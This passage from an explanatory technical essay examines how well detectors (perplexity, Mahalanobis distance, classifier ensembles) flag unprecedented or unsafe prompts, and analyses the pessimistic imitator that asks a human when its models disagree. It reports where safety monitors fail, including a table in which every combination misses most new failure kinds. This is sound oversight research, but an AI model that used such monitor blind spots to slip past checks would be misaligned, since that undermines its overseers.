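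Perplexity also reflects how rare the words are. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) compares surprisal with scores for how novel a metaphor is. For Pythia-70M, a small model, surprisal's correlation with these scores was 0.62 after 268 million tokens of training but 0.46 after 15 billion. The correlation between the scores and the words' rarity in the training data stayed at about 0.63. A detector based on perplexity may therefore rate a new idea in common words as less novel than an old idea in rare ones.

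Perplexity also doesn't reliably show how well a model will perform on unfamiliar data. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares versions of a model saved during training. Versions with lower perplexity performed better on familiar data (*r* = −0.94), but on unfamiliar data the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities.

A prompt from 2050 may have low perplexity because people have written many stories set in the future. Low perplexity could therefore mean only that the prompt resembles a novel.

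### Distance from known examples

A detector can instead measure how far a prompt is from a set of examples inside the network. The usual method averages the network's internal states over all the tokens to get a single list of numbers, $\bar z$. If $\mu$ is the mean of these lists over the examples and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

$$d^2=(\bar z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar z-\mu)$$

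A difference counts for more in a direction in which the examples vary little.

Averaging causes trouble here too, as *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows with a two-token example. Suppose every normal text has one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while every anomalous text has them at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so a detector that relies on the average can't tell them apart. Their method learns which tokens to give more weight.

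They tested both methods on a model trained to summarise BBC articles, with the threshold set to accept 95% of such articles. The standard distance missed 2.4% of Reddit posts but 92% of articles from other news outlets, including CNN. The new method missed no Reddit posts and 13% of the other news articles. A paper from 2050 is more like those news articles, since it would be a familiar kind of document from an unfamiliar source. It might also be harder to detect, because a news organisation's style affects a whole article, while a false date might change only one line.

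A detector that reads a network's internal state can use only the distinctions the network represents. Feng and colleagues point out that a network can lose distinctions that didn't matter in training. If a model gives 2058 as the current year but still uses verb tenses as if it were the 2020s, its internal state may contain little sign that the date affects what it will write.

### Disagreement and classifiers

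Another kind of detector compares several models trained on the same data. It can measure how much their predictions differ or take the most alarming score. Feng and colleagues took the most alarming score from five safety classifiers, and this worked slightly worse than using one. The five gave such similar scores that the extra four added almost nothing.

The remaining method is to train a classifier on real documents and constructed prompts. With equal numbers of each, the ideal classifier's odds are

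$$\frac{P(\text{constructed}\mid x)}{P(\text{real}\mid x)}=\frac{p_{\text{constructed}}(x)}{p_{\text{real}}(x)}$$

A classifier that distinguishes prompts from real documents would show a user how easy a prompt is to recognise as a prompt. If a strong classifier can't tell the difference, the model may not be able to either. But this test doesn't measure whether a human author has ever occupied the context, because an ordinary request typed to a model is constructed too. The classifier might flag a clumsily worded request for a book review, and it would miss a perfect forgery of a superhuman proof.

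Researchers do not appear to have tested this kind of classifier directly on language model prompts. Hofmann and colleagues note that the general approach is difficult because examples of anomalies rarely represent all those that will appear later. A classifier trained on fake papers from 2050 might miss a fake interview with a superhuman chemist.

Feng and colleagues trained a related classifier to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones, then tested it on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of its training data. It caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations, but an average of only 31.3% across the seven new kinds. They also added other detectors' scores to the classifier's. The table shows results for a model with 9 billion parameters, with each threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

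| Detector | New failures caught (average of the seven kinds) | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Five classifiers | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Classifier and perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Classifier and distance | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Classifier, perplexity and distance | 39.2% | 97.8% |

The extra detectors helped. With them, a small classifier did at least as well as one about 20 times its size without them. But every combination missed more than half of the new failures.

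The Swahili conversations were translations of ordinary safe ones, and millions of people write in Swahili. The distance detector flagged nearly all of them because its examples included no Swahili, so it was measuring novelty relative to those examples rather than to human writing. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the examples reduced the share flagged to 7.6%. This easily corrects false alarms, but it relies on someone judging correctly which alarms are false. Adding 20 prompts dated 2050 might make the detector accept those too.

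False alarms matter more when unprecedented prompts are rare. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is unprecedented, and a detector flags 40% of the unprecedented prompts and 1% of the ordinary ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it would flag 40 unprecedented ones and 999 ordinary ones. A reviewer would have to read 1,039 prompts to find those 40, and the detector would miss the other 60 unprecedented prompts.

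### Confidence away from the data

Neural imitators can become more certain in situations unlike their training data, which makes a separate detector more necessary. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found this in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. One of their tests used recordings of a simulated robot hand opening a door. For each situation, the imitator predicted an average action and a variance, which shows how widely the action might differ from that average. The variance was small near the recordings and fell almost to zero away from them.

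The researchers attribute this to ordinary training, which uses the network's capacity to fit the demonstrations and doesn't reward uncertainty outside them. They compared the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from the similarity between a new situation and the recorded ones. The Gaussian process's variance increased as situations became less similar to those recorded.

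An imitator's overconfidence matters when developers penalise an agent for straying from the imitator. If the agent's average action differs from the imitator's by $\Delta$, and the imitator's variance is $\sigma^2$, the KL penalty includes the term $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. For a difference of 0.1, this term is 0.5 nats when the variance is 0.01 and 50 nats when it is 0.0001. If the imitator is overconfident, the agent therefore incurs a very large penalty for departing from a bad guess.

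To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues gave several imitators the same average actions and changed only the method of calculating the variance. Agents penalised for straying from the Gaussian process learned to open the door nearly every time. They succeeded at most 20% of the time when the variance came from an ensemble of networks or from a method that randomly switches off parts of one network.

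Cohen and colleagues argue that the idealised Bayesian imitator in Theorem 1 has to be uncertain in new situations, and that an optimiser can exploit this uncertainty. The neural imitator has the opposite problem, because it keeps the agent close to a single guess that nothing in the data supports. Only the Bayesian imitator's predictions show that it is uncertain.

Language models may not behave like these robot imitators. They give a probability to each possible token instead of an average and a variance, and the base models tested by Cao and colleagues drifted towards randomness in their own text. Replacing language models with a Gaussian process isn't practical, because exact calculations have handled only a little over a million data points, far fewer than the tokens in a language model's training text. Someone would also have to choose how to measure the similarity of two situations,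 which again raises the problem of deciding which likenesses are relevant.

### The pessimistic imitator

The pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda treats uncertainty as a reason to ask. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does the following:

1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. These are the plausible models.
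2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Suppose an assistant that handles someone's email considers two models of that person, A with weight 0.6 and B with weight 0.4. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, both are plausible, because each has more than a tenth of the total weight.

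| Action | Model A | Model B | Weighted average | Pessimistic imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply | 70% | 50% | 62% | 50% |
| Forward | 30% | 40% | 34% | 30% |
| Delete | 0% | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Ask the person | – | – | – | 20% |

An imitator that averaged the models would delete one email in 25. The pessimistic imitator never deletes an email on its own, because A might be right that the person never would. If it asks and the person deletes the email, A is ruled out. The imitator then uses B and deletes 10% of similar emails without asking. If the person forwards the email instead, the weights change to 0.53 and 0.47, and the imitator keeps both models.

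The choice of $\alpha$ matters. At 0.5, B would not be plausible, and the imitator would copy A without ever asking.

Suppose an email arrives from a regulator for the first time. Model A assigns probability 1 to the person replying, and model B assigns probability 1 to the person forwarding it. The lower of the two probabilities is zero for every action, so the imitator always asks the person what to do. The earlier emails may not have shown that the models would disagree here, but one answer from the person shows which model is right.

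As long as the correct model is plausible, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any limit on an agent's divergence from the imitator therefore also applies to its divergence from the demonstrator, which is why Cohen and colleagues want to use the imitator to restrain reinforcement learning agents.

### The travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate the method with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. To make each recommendation, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Each of these twelve probabilities has three possible values, so the imitator starts with $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models of the agent.

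A client leaves if the recommendations so far are over 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own. For example, a client who always wants a Michelin-starred restaurant leaves after the first recommendation without a star.

The researchers set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$, which keeps even very unlikely models under consideration. After 1,000 steps of one run, the probability of a particular recommendation for the second client ranged from 11% to 44% across plausible models, so the imitator used the lowest value, 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the agent an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients request a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so it asked the agent on roughly 4% of requests.

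This shows the method can save a demonstrator a lot of work, but the example is very favourable to it. The correct model is on the list, the same three clients return throughout, the agent can always answer, and no unprecedented situation arises.

### The guarantee on unlikely events

A bad event can still be somewhat more likely under the imitator, because both its own choices and the demonstrator's answers can cause it. In the email example, suppose A is correct. The imitator forwards an email on its own 30% of the time and asks the person 20% of the time, and the person forwards it in 30% of those cases. The total is 36%, or 1.2 times the demonstrator's rate of 30%. In general, if the imitator asks with probability $\theta$, an action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as under the demonstrator. These increases can multiply over a long run.

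The researchers prove a bound for whole runs. Let $p$ be the probability that a bad event would happen within $t$ steps if the demonstrator acted throughout. The probability that it happens under the imitator, while the correct model stays plausible, is at most

$$\frac{t^2s}{\left(\log\frac{t^2s}{27p}-3\log\log\left(1+\frac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3},\qquad s=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

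Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible actions and $w$ is the correct model's initial weight. The bound approaches zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, two equally weighted models, $\alpha=0.01$ and 100 steps, the demonstrator's probability of causing the event would have to be below about one in $10^{21{,}000}$ to guarantee that the imitator causes it at most 1% of the time. The theorem is therefore reassuring about events that the demonstrator would never cause, but it provides almost no assurance about events that are merely rare.

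The bound on questions is also loose. It limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, so the imitator may keep asking forever if it asks less and less often. If all the models in the travel agency start with equal weight, the bound is about $2\times10^{50}$, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. In practice, the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees.

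The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- **The correct model is on the list.** Cohen, Hutter and Nanda accept that this is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will always be somewhat wrong.
- **The developers choose a good $\alpha$.** The chance that the correct model ever stops being plausible is at most $\alpha/w$, which is 2% in the numerical example above. But developers rarely know $w$, and the researchers offer no general way to estimate it.
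- **The world reacts only to the action.** Clients must treat a recommendation the same way whether the agent or the imitator chose it.

The method is also intractable in its general form, because the list contains too many programs to run. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody knows how to approximate it practically, and that no leading language model works this way. An ensemble of networks might be a step toward a practical approximation, but they are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. Feng and colleagues' five classifiers were similar to one another, which suggests that such coverage would be hard to establish.

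Unlike the travel agency example, language lets models disagree over wording that hardly matters. Suppose one model starts an apology with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Apologies" 10%, and another has these percentages reversed. The imitator uses the lower probability for each word, 10%, so it asks a human the remaining 80% of the time. Even if it asked about only 1% of tokens, it would interrupt a human ten times during a 1,000-token letter. A practical version would probably have to compare whole replies by meaning, which again requires a measure of relevant likeness.

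### Whom the imitator can ask

The guarantee holds only if a demonstrator could have acted in the same situation. Many new situations meet this condition, including the first email from a regulator, but the contexts of most interest to users often don't.

| Context | Who can answer today | What the answer provides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A complaint to a new phone company | A customer | A real example |
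| Notes from years of simulated research | The researcher being simulated | That researcher's actual response |
| A diary from Mars | Nobody on Mars | A guess from Earth |
| A paper from 2050 | Nobody in 2050 | A present-day forecast or story |
| A proof by a superhuman mathematician | Nobody with that ability | The best human attempt |
| Text by an AI | The AI, if it exists | An example that isn't human |

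A person can respond to a request for a paper from 2050, but only as a present-day author imagining that year. Many people have done this, so the response has human precedent, but it gives the imitator no evidence about which of its models would correctly predict an author who really lived then. The same applies to a mathematician asked to write as someone far more able. In both cases, the imitator's list of models can't include a correct model of the demonstrator, because no such demonstrator exists.

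Waiting helps with some of these contexts. A person may one day write a diary on Mars, and people will write papers in 2050, but by then no one will need a prediction of those texts. Waiting won't produce a human who matches the superhuman author in the prompt, although people may become better at mathematics.

A person could instead decide whether to allow the prompt, which is easier than writing the answer. A reviewer can see that a request names a superhuman author even if they couldn't do that author's work. This would help enforce the rules on prompts, provided the detectors flag the request or the reviewer reads every prompt. Human review is less useful for judging the output, since a reviewer who can't write a superhuman proof may not be able to find a mistake in one.

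The pessimistic imitator won't necessarily ask a human about such prompts either. If all its plausible models treat a paper from 2050 as fiction, they may largely agree on how a novelist would continue it, and the imitator will write the story. If some treat it as a genuine paper and others as fiction, the imitator will often ask, but nobody can give the genuine answer. Cohen and colleagues would let an agent refuse to act in such cases. Refusing keeps the system within human precedent but doesn't give the user the paper from 2050.
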